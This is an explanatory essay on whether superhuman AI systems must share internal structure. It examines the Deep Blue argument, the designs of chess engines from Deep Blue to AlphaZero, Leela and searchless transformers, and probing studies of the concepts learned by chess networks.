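# Must superhuman AI systems share internal structure? How different designs reach superhuman performance in the same domain

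## The question and the levels at which two systems can be alike

Several computer programs play chess better than any human, and they were not all built the same way. Programs also beat the best players at Go and poker, and large AI models outperform people at a growing number of other tasks. It is an open question whether systems that reach this level by different methods must be alike inside. The answer matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm. If all highly capable systems must have much the same internal structure, researchers who study one learn something about the others, including ones that nobody has built yet. If their structures can be unrelated, researchers may have to start afresh with each new system.

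### The argument from Deep Blue

One argument for variety starts from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1989 Kasparov told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence included intuition and imagination. In February 1996 an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him with no forced way of winning it back, and he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match. Deep Blue found such moves by looking far ahead and scoring the outcomes with a fairly simple formula. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov had pictured a chess machine as a human player without the intuition and expected it to play like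 one, when he was facing "a different kind of cognition".

Their argument has six steps:

1. Kasparov played at world-champion level, and his play depended on an intuitive feel for positions and on a passion for the game. A rising human player who suddenly lost that passion would be crippled.
2. Deep Blue beat him.
3. Deep Blue had neither the learned feel nor the passion. Its engineers understood its code in full, so nobody has to guess about this.
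4. So chess at Kasparov's level requires neither, and the human method is not the only one that works.
5. Acting effectively in the wider world is like chess in this respect.
6. So AI systems that surpass people in the wider world need not think as people do, and probably will not.

The claim about chess needs only one counterexample, and Deep Blue is a good one. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that Stockfish, a stronger player and one of the best current chess programs, beats the best humans without being happy or sad. The evidence on intuition is more mixed, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Stockfish now includes a component that judges positions without looking ahead, which probably captures something like Kasparov's sense of a loose pawn formation, and the program plays worse without it. So a machine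 could match Kasparov without intuition, but the strongest machines have since acquired something that serves the same function. A feature that is unnecessary at one level of strength may still be useful, or even required, at a higher one.

Yudkowsky and Soares generalize from chess to steering the world, which they write "will almost surely follow a similar pattern" in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, also from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point to airplanes, which fly without flapping, to robot arms, which work without blood, and to transistors, which are very unlike neurons. These examples show how easily people mistake the only method they have seen for the only method there is. They are weaker evidence about how many methods exist, since each adds just one alternative to the biological original. The airplane also shares something with birds, since its wings hold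 it up by pushing air downward, as a gliding bird's do. Whether bird and airplane fly "in the same way" depends on the level of detail at which they are compared.

Comparing Deep Blue with Kasparov also means comparing a machine with a human, so it doesn't show how much two machines built by separate teams to do the same job would differ.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky had described the general picture behind this argument in 2008, in the essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, now on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. The dot sits inside a region of minds smarter than ours that we would still recognize as people. A larger region surrounding that one contains whatever such people might grow into. Everything else lies outside, including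 most of the AI systems that anyone could build. He says two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

Yudkowsky calculates that a trillion bits are enough to specify about two to the trillionth power different minds. Any one of them could disprove a claim about all minds, or prove a claim that at least one mind has some property. He therefore distrusts any sentence that begins "all minds" or "no mind".

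The argument is sound as a warning, but the number has little bearing on whether superhuman systems must share internal structure. Almost none of those strings of bits would play a legal game of chess, let alone a good one. The question concerns the much smaller set of designs that succeed at a hard task, and especially those that engineers are likely to find. The designs in such a set can all share some feature even if the set is enormous. For example, there are endlessly many correct programs for adding two numbers, and all of them have to handle carrying somehow.

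The essay also gives the example of ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine inside cells. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria because they all inherited it and it has changed little since. Similarly, two chess programs may look alike because one team borrowed the other's idea, in which case the likeness is not evidence of what chess requires. The informative comparisons are between independent designs, where neither was trained on the other's outputs or copied from its method.

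The British computer scientist Aaron Sloman described such a space much earlier, in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". Philip Ball (2022) quotes him at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman expected the space to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum, not any kind of continuum", with many sharp divisions and many extremes. He wanted researchers to chart it by classifying what different minds can and cannot do, and then to explain what gives each its abilities. Others have since broadened the idea. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrials and every kind of AI that people might build, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. Yudkowsky stresses the size of the space, but Sloman was more interested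 in its structure, which determines whether good chess players, or good scientists, cluster in one part of it.

### What "superhuman" means

A system has superhuman performance when its results in a stated domain beat those of the best humans under stated conditions. The domain can be very narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts calculators as superhuman at arithmetic and bats as superhuman at interpreting sonar. The definition includes conditions because they affect the results. For example, a program might beat everyone when each side has five minutes for the game but lose to somebody when each side has a month.

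A system can also beat the best humans overall without being better in every situation. Imagine a chess program that wins 95 games out of 100 against the world champion but loses the other five from the same kind of blocked position, one that any decent club player would handle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this sort of profile to be normal for AI. They call it "strange intelligence", meaning superhuman insight alongside errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one domain. Their main example is image recognition, where researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people can't see. They compare this with optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that they are unintelligent.

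Errors are useful evidence about internal structure. If two programs win equally often but make mistakes in different positions, something inside them must differ. Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence that two programs are alike inside, since quite different methods can fail on the same hard case.

### Three levels of likeness

Two systems can be alike in the problem they solve, in the algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) they run, or in the representations and parameters that implement the algorithm. For example, two programs can sort the same list of a thousand names with different algorithms. One takes the names one at a time and slides each into its place among those already in order, the way card players arrange a hand. The other splits the list in half, keeps splitting the halves until every piece holds a single name, and then merges the pieces back together in order. Both return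 the same alphabetical list, but if the names start in random order, the first program makes about 250,000 comparisons and the second makes fewer than 9,000.

Two programs can use the same algorithm but different representations. For example, both might use the merging method, but one keeps the names side by side in a single block of memory, while the other scatters them and stores, with each name, the address of the next.

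A problem can constrain every algorithm of a given class that solves it. A thousand names can be arranged in an enormous number of orders, and each comparison of two names answers only one yes-or-no question, so any program that sorts purely by comparing pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. A program that sorts the names into 26 bins by first letter is not bound by this limit, because it does not work by comparing pairs. A claim about what all successful systems "must" contain therefore always covers some class of systems, and the obvious way to challenge it is to look for a method outside that class.

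The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar division in his work on vision: what a system computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs them. Marr put representation on the same level as the algorithm, but for neural networks it is easier to group it with the parameters, because both can be measured directly and the algorithm usually cannot. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" when systems that are alike at one level differ at a lower one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that humans, birds and octopuses can probably all feel pain although no single physical state is common to them, and Jerry Fodor built on this in 1974 to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. Some critics reply that neuroscientists routinely get results by assuming that different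 species have similar mechanisms.

### Networks, training and search

Human programmers wrote Deep Blue's code, so people can read its algorithm directly. Most of the systems in later comparisons contain a neural network, whose algorithm can't be read in the same way.

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing anything negative with zero, and passes the result on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. An input such as a chess position or a photograph enters as a list of numbers and produces a pattern of activity across the units. That pattern is the network's representation of the input.

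Training sets the network's parameters, which start out more or less random. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The builders choose the arrangement of the units, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the algorithm that emerges. They usually do not know what that algorithm is, and finding out takes experiments on the finished network.

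Researchers tend to compare two networks by their representations, asking for instance whether both treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Comparing them parameter by parameter does not help much, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same.

In game programs, search is the explicit exploration of possible future moves before choosing one. An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. Programmers can write one by hand, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or train a network to do it. A policy network maps a position directly to probabilities over moves. In self-play, a system learns from games against copies of itself. It needs no human games, because the result of each game shows which side's moves to make more likely, and its opponents get stronger as it does.

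### Must they, do they, and would it matter for goals?

People often conflate three questions: whether capable systems must share some piece of structure, whether they do share it, and, if so, why. A single capable system without the piece shows that it isn't necessary. Finding out whether systems do share it takes measurement. They might share it even if nothing forces them to. Nearly all English-language keyboards have the QWERTY layout, though other layouts work well. AI developers likewise use similar chips, similar training methods and overlapping data, so if their networks turn out alike, habit may be the reason.

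Whether shared structure would bring shared goals is a separate question. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that two minds that predict the world extremely well will tend to make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but two minds that steer it extremely well will often steer toward different ends. For example, changing one line of a chess program's code could make it play the move with the lowest score after its usual search, instead of the highest. Its search and evaluation function would be unchanged, but the program would now steer toward losing.

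Deep Blue and Kasparov illustrate the opposite combination, since they worked very differently inside but both played to win. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that a superintelligence would probably lack human drives such as curiosity, and would want things that people do not. They may be right, but the chess match is not evidence that a superintelligence would want different things, because both players had the same goal.

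## Chess: four designs that play at or above the level of the best humans

A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, the next four moves can go about 810,000 ways and the next eight more than 650 billion. No computer can follow every line to the end of the game, so a program has to stop early and evaluate the positions it has reached, ignore most of the moves, or both. Four designs handle this differently: Deep Blue, Stockfish, AlphaZero (with its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero), and a recent group of networks that choose a move without searching.

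### Deep Blue: special chips and a handcrafted evaluation

The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 was an IBM supercomputer made of 30 linked computers, each with 16 chips that the team had designed only for chess. Each of the 480 chips could list the legal moves in a position, search ahead and score the results. Its builders designed the machine to search an average of 200 million positions a second, but during the match it averaged about 126 million in searches longer than a minute.

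Deep Blue's engineers based its evaluation function on human chess knowledge. They tried to put every consideration they could find in chess books onto the chip, then added terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer play. Each term added or subtracted points, and the total was the position's score. Deep Blue had none of Kasparov's intuition, but it contained a good deal of the chess judgment that players had written down over the years. Its victory therefore didn't show that a program could win without human knowledge, and that question stayed open for another twenty years.

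### Stockfish: alpha-beta search

Stockfish is a free, open-source program that runs on ordinary processors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of the 2016 version and notes that Deep Blue had most of them too. Both programs are built around alpha-beta search, which finds the best move assuming each side always picks what is best for itself, and skips any line of play that cannot affect the answer.

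A small example shows how the skipping works. White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White. It works through the table from left to right and top to bottom.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −3 | skipped | skipped | −3 at most |
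| C | 0 | skipped | skipped | 0 at most |

Black would answer A with the reply that leaves White least, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B leads to −3, so B is worth at most −3 to White. That is worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program does not examine them. It drops C for the same reason. The program has scored five positions instead of nine and still has exactly the right answer. "Alpha" and "beta" are the two running bounds on what each side can already guarantee.

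With $b$ moves in each position and a search $d$ moves deep, a full search scores $b^d$ positions. Alpha-beta search needs only $2b^{d/2}-1$ of them at best, for even $d$, so it can look about twice as far ahead for the same work. The exponent halves because proving that a move is good enough takes just one good answer to each of the opponent's replies, so the search has to consider every legal move only at every other turn. With 30 legal moves and a depth of eight, the count falls from 656 billion to about 1.6 million in the best case. At 70 million positions a second, this cuts the search time from about two and a half hours to two hundredths of a second.

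The saving depends on trying the best moves first. If the program in the example had started with B and considered Black's best reply last each time, it would have scored all nine positions. Stockfish therefore runs a shallow search first and uses the results to order the moves for a deeper one. It also takes shortcuts that could in principle miss something, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply. It plays out any exchange of pieces before scoring the position, because a count taken after one side captures a queen but before the other recaptures would be badly wrong.

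### The network that replaced Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions much as Deep Blue did, by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its developers then added a small neural network called NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the idea came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, and that the developers trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. The network thus learned to predict, without searching, roughly the score such a search would give.

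The network is fast because the program rarely has to recompute the first layer in full. The inputs are simple facts, such as whether a white knight is on a particular square, and the first layer adds up a set of weights for each fact that is true. A typical move changes only a few of these facts. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square, adds those for its new one, and keeps the rest of the sum. It then recomputes only the later layers in full, which are small.

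Even so, the network was slower than the old formula. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version examined more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as before. It was stronger all the same, by more than 80 points on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in ratings into a predicted score. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

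$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50% against the other. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64%, one rated 200 points higher 76%, and one rated 400 points higher 91%. A new version of a program that gains 80 points is expected to score about 61% against the old version.

According to the Stockfish team, version 12, the first release with NNUE, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. (Testers play games in pairs with the colors reversed so that neither program benefits from an unbalanced opening.) Stockfish kept its handcrafted formula alongside the network until the team removed it in version 16.1, in 2024. The program still uses alpha-beta search, and the team reports that version 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware.

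### AlphaZero: self-play and Monte Carlo tree search

Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero without human games or chess advice. They supplied little beyond the rules and a network whose layout matched the grid of the board. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy, $p$, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, $v$, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

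Training began with random parameters and repeated three steps:

1. AlphaZero played games against itself. Before each move, it ran a search of 800 simulations guided by the current network. The search produced its own probabilities over moves, $\pi$, which were usually better than the network's first guess.
2. At the end of each game, the rules gave the result, $z$.
3. For positions from these games, a computer adjusted the network's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce the quantity

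$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the predicted result gets closer to the real one. The second shrinks as the policy gets closer to the search's probabilities, and the third discourages large parameters. Because the policy learns to imitate the search, the next round of searches starts from a better policy and produces better probabilities for it to imitate. Training took nine hours and 44 million games on about 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

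The search itself is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree unevenly. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move along the path. At each step down, the program works out a score for every legal move and takes the move with the highest. In simplified notation, the formula that Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gives for this score is

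$$Q + \frac{c\,P\sqrt{N}}{n + 1}$$

- $Q$ is the average result so far of the simulations that chose the move.
- $P$ is the probability that the policy gives to the move before any search.
- $n$ is the number of simulations that have already chosen the move, and $N$ is the total for all moves in the position.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how much weight the second part gets against the first.

The second part works as a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected. Take a position with three legal moves after 100 simulations, and let $c$ be 2:

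| Move | Average result | Policy | Simulations | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.36 | 29 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The next simulation goes to C because one simulation is too little evidence to dismiss it, even though C has the worst average and the policy gives it a low probability. If the result is again zero, C's total falls to 0.27 and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations, which here is A. AlphaZero only occasionally re-examines unpromising moves, whereas an alpha-beta program has to refute every alternative.

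AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's slower search suited a neural network because it averages over many evaluations, which tends to cancel errors. Alpha-beta search builds its answer from extreme scores, so one badly wrong evaluation can travel up the tree and decide the move. This explanation fitted the record at the time, when alpha-beta programs with neural networks couldn't compete with faster handcrafted ones. NNUE has since shown that alpha-beta search works very well with a neural network if the network is fast enough.

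### The 2017 match and the argument over its conditions

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Critics of the match included Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. He objected that both programs had exactly one minute for every move, which made Stockfish's code for spending extra time on critical moves useless. He also objected that Stockfish was a year-old version and ran on 64 processor threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. There was also no agreed way to match the hardware, since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's AI chips. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match at normal tournament time limits, with more memory for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. The objections had some merit, because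 AlphaZero's lead shrank to about 50 Elo points, but it was still clearly ahead.

AlphaZero's lead did not last. By early 2020, the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, which still used a handcrafted evaluation, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Results from different tests can't be combined exactly, but the older design had evidently not reached its limit when AlphaZero beat it. For a few years, two programs with very little in common were close in strength and far above any human, which matters more than who won for the question of whether strong chess programs must be alike.

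### Leela Chess Zero and the Chessformer network

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but the open-source program Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's published method, using self-play games generated on volunteers' computers. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project was started by Gary Linscott, who was also a co-author of Stockfish. Leela beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½ in the May 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading competition for chess programs, according to the wiki.

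Leela's early networks were convolutional, a type common in image recognition. Each layer combines information from neighboring squares, so connecting two distant squares takes many layers. This suits chess poorly, because a bishop in one corner can capture a piece in the opposite corner. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In a transformer, each element of the input, here each of the 64 squares, can draw directly on every other, with weights that the network computes for each case. *Chessformer* also added a component that adjusts these weights according to the position on the board. For example, one part of the network may link a rook's square to the squares a rook's move away.

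With the new network, Leela gained more than 100 Elo points over a convolutional network of about the same size, at each of three time limits. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later won three TCEC events: the 32-program knockout Cup 11, where Leela beat Stockfish in the final, and Swiss 6 and 7, which had around 40 programs each. Stockfish has the better record in TCEC's main league, which it had won nine times in a row by the release of version 17 in 2024.

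### What the 2026 ratings mean

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, as of April 19, 2026, from the main list of the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer group. The 208-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same group's ratings for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 and Leela 4080, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

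These lists can differ without contradicting each other because they use different starting positions, time limits and opponents. Leela's strength also depends heavily on the graphics card it runs on, while Stockfish does not use one. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, agreed with a fellow tester that no hardware setup is fair to both. The level of a whole list is also arbitrary, because the Elo formula uses only rating differences. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3829 on a third list that Banks reports, for another variant with shuffled starting positions, and Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, give it 3692.

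Ratings of chess programs and ratings of people are not on the same scale, because the two groups hardly ever play each other under rating conditions. Human ratings come from games between humans. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, lists grandmasters rated from 2536 to 2653 among the biggest risers of September 2026. If the scales were the same, a grandmaster rated 2653 would be expected to score about three points in a thousand games against Stockfish, rated 3652. That prediction may be roughly right, but it is not based on games between programs and grandmasters.

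There is better evidence than the rating lists that the best programs are superhuman. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and programs have improved enormously since. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would play level with the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. The estimate doesn't come from a match, but a thousandfold margin leaves plenty of room for error.

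### Transformers that choose a move without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took ten million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish 16 assess every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. One copy of Stockfish would have needed 24 years to produce the resulting 15 billion or so assessments. They then trained transformers to predict these assessments. During a game, the network predicts its side's chance of winning after each legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest chance, without working out the opponent's replies.

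Memorizing positions would not get a network far, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games of a few minutes) against human players on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, and say that the description holds only against humans. Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was 2299. They offer three possible explanations for the gap:

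- Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to go wrong.
- Humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may have drifted apart.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs punish them more reliably.

The network receives only the current position, so when several moves looked certain to win, it could keep switching between plans and never finish the game. In such cases, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves. They also added a check for moves that would allow a draw by repetition.

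A rating of 2895 is below those of the best humans on Lichess. Carlson's collection of fast games from the site includes 105 verified human players rated 3000 or more. Fast games also favor programs the most, because they leave humans little time to calculate, and Ruoss and colleagues report no games at slower speeds.

Other searchless networks are stronger. Monroe and colleagues tested their Chessformer network without search, on a scale where the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299. Chessformer was rated 2374 when it played its policy's first choice, using less than a fiftieth of that network's computation. It was rated 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best, which implies an expected score of about 72% against Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. This second method is a borderline case of searchless play. Monroe and Chalmers (2024),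 in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe the same procedure in an earlier version of the network as "emulating a search of depth 1".

On the published results, no searchless network has shown superhuman performance. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has reached grandmaster level against humans in fast games. The Chessformer network may well be better, but Monroe and colleagues report no match against top humans. Adding its 167-point lead to 2895 would give a rating above 3050, level with elite blitz players, but the two figures come from different groups of opponents, so the sum is weak evidence of how it would perform against humans.

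Search still makes these networks much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's network was rated 2418 when it judged the position after each legal move, and 2858 when it used a search of 400 simulations. AlphaZero's network rose from 1992 to 2470. With a gain of 440 to 480 points, a network using search would be expected to score more than 90% against the same network without it.

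### How many of the designs are independent

The designs combine two main parts, a search and a way of judging positions:

| Search | Judgment of positions | Examples | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta | Handcrafted formula | Deep Blue, Stockfish up to version 11 | Superhuman |
| Alpha-beta | Small, fast network | Stockfish from version 12 | Superhuman |
| Monte Carlo | Large network | AlphaZero, Leela | Superhuman |
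| Monte Carlo | No neural network | Earlier experimental programs | Much weaker than alpha-beta programs |
| None | Large network | Ruoss and colleagues, Chessformer alone | Grandmaster or somewhat above, in fast games |

Three of the five combinations are superhuman, which suggests that chess doesn't require one particular design. The count supports this only if the designs are independent.

Deep Blue and the older Stockfish are variations on one design, with different hardware and formulas. AlphaZero is independent of both. It learned from its own games, and Silver and colleagues state that it uses none of the techniques they list for Stockfish. Leela's method comes from AlphaZero's papers, so its success confirms that the method works but does not add another design.

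Stockfish's current networks are not independent of Leela. The connection began in 2021, when a contributor to the Leela Chess Zero blog, looking for an April Fools' joke, thought of training an NNUE network on Leela's data. That June, the Leela project announced in *The importance of open data* (2021) that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on the same data as Leela's own networks. The Stockfish team named the collaboration as one of two major steps behind version 14. The link has since become closer. The team trained version 18 with more than 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team says it had a strong Leela network rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

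The searchless networks come at the end of this chain. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on the judgments of Stockfish 16. They describe Stockfish 16's network as trained on the estimates of an earlier, handcrafted Stockfish, but the two projects' announcements show that Leela's data had entered the process two years before that version. Monroe and colleagues trained the Chessformer network directly on games that an earlier Leela had played against itself, with search. Both networks therefore learned from engines that searched, and they show that a network can learn much of what a search finds and then play well without one. These experiments do not show whether a network could reach the same level if no search had taken part in its training.

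That leaves two independent designs with superhuman results: alpha-beta search with a handcrafted evaluation, and Monte Carlo tree search guided by a network trained through self-play. Counting more programs would add few independent designs. Banks's Fischer Random list has 55 engines, all rated above 3650, but Monroe and Chalmers note that most modern engines pair a traditional tree search with an NNUE evaluation.

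At a high enough level of description, even these two designs could count as one. Both search a tree of future moves and score the positions they reach, an approach that dates from the first proposals for chess programs around 1950. In more detail, they share little. One scores positions with human rules, takes the highest or lowest score, and needs hundreds of times as many positions as the other, which scores positions with learned parameters and averages the results.

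The leading programs have also become more alike since 2017, as Stockfish adopted a neural network. This is partly because learned evaluation works better. The first NNUE networks made Stockfish stronger even though they halved its speed and used none of Leela's data. Since 2021, however, Stockfish's networks have learned from Leela's data, so the two programs could judge positions similarly for that reason alone. A comparison meant to show what chess itself requires should therefore pair AlphaZero or Leela with a version of Stockfish from before June 2021.

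## Inside chess networks: shared concepts, learned look-ahead and different blind spots

Alpha-beta search with a handcrafted evaluation and Monte Carlo tree search with a self-trained network are very different designs, but they could still compute much the same things. To find out whether they do, researchers have studied the internal activity of AlphaZero's and Leela's networks.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

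A linear probe is a simple model that tries to predict some fact about the input from a network's activity. Researchers pick a concept that they can calculate for any position, such as how freely White's pieces can move compared with Black's. They run the network on many positions, record the activity $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the units in one layer, and look for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict the concept's value $c$:

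$$\hat{c} = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

They then test the probe on new positions. The usual score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The probe has to be simple. A powerful one could work out the concept from the positions of the pieces by itself, and its success would tell researchers nothing about the network.

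McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for chess concepts at every layer and at many points during a million-step training run. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and 116 of the researchers' own, such as forks and pins. From about step 64,000 on, a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. The same probe did very badly early in training, so a probe can't easily get the score from just any network.

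AlphaZero learned nothing from Stockfish, so this compares independent designs. Their agreement on the total score is not very surprising, since two systems that are both good at identifying who is winning must often agree. The more specific concepts are better evidence. Probes could detect quite accurately whether a player could capture the enemy queen, or whether the opponent was threatening checkmate.

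Many concepts became readable at around training step 32,000. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. Material mattered from about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weight of each type of piece settled close to its conventional value in human chess. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have copied these values. The most likely explanation is that the rules of chess make a rook worth more than a bishop for anyone who plays well.

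Probes did poorly on some concepts, including several that involve pawns, though the probes themselves may be at fault. Even a successful probe shows only that the network contains the information, or something closely correlated with it, not that the network uses it.

### Separate training runs with different openings

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run, which differed only in its random starting point, and the concepts developed in much the same way. The choice of openings was less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White brings a bishop to b5 on the third move, and Black usually answers by moving a pawn to a6 or a knight to f6. The policies from four runs gave these replies very different probabilities:

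| Training run | Pawn to a6 | Knight to f6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major theoretical difference between the two replies. The choice therefore has little effect on playing strength, and which reply a run prefers is left to chance. But a player that ignored material would soon lose, so every successful run has to learn about it.

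The probes' largest errors also revealed a difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish handle exchanges. In 12 of the positions with the worst predictions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore the coming capture because its search plays out exchanges before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture when it evaluates the position.

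### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the two. Each such direction was a candidate concept.

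They tested the method on known strategic themes first. Pushing the network's activity in a theme's direction could make it solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses such information. They then put the new candidates through two filters:

- A concept had to be teachable. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trained on examples of the concept, and then had to choose AlphaZero's move more often in new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
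- A concept had to be novel, meaning that patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles before trying new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

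| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain.

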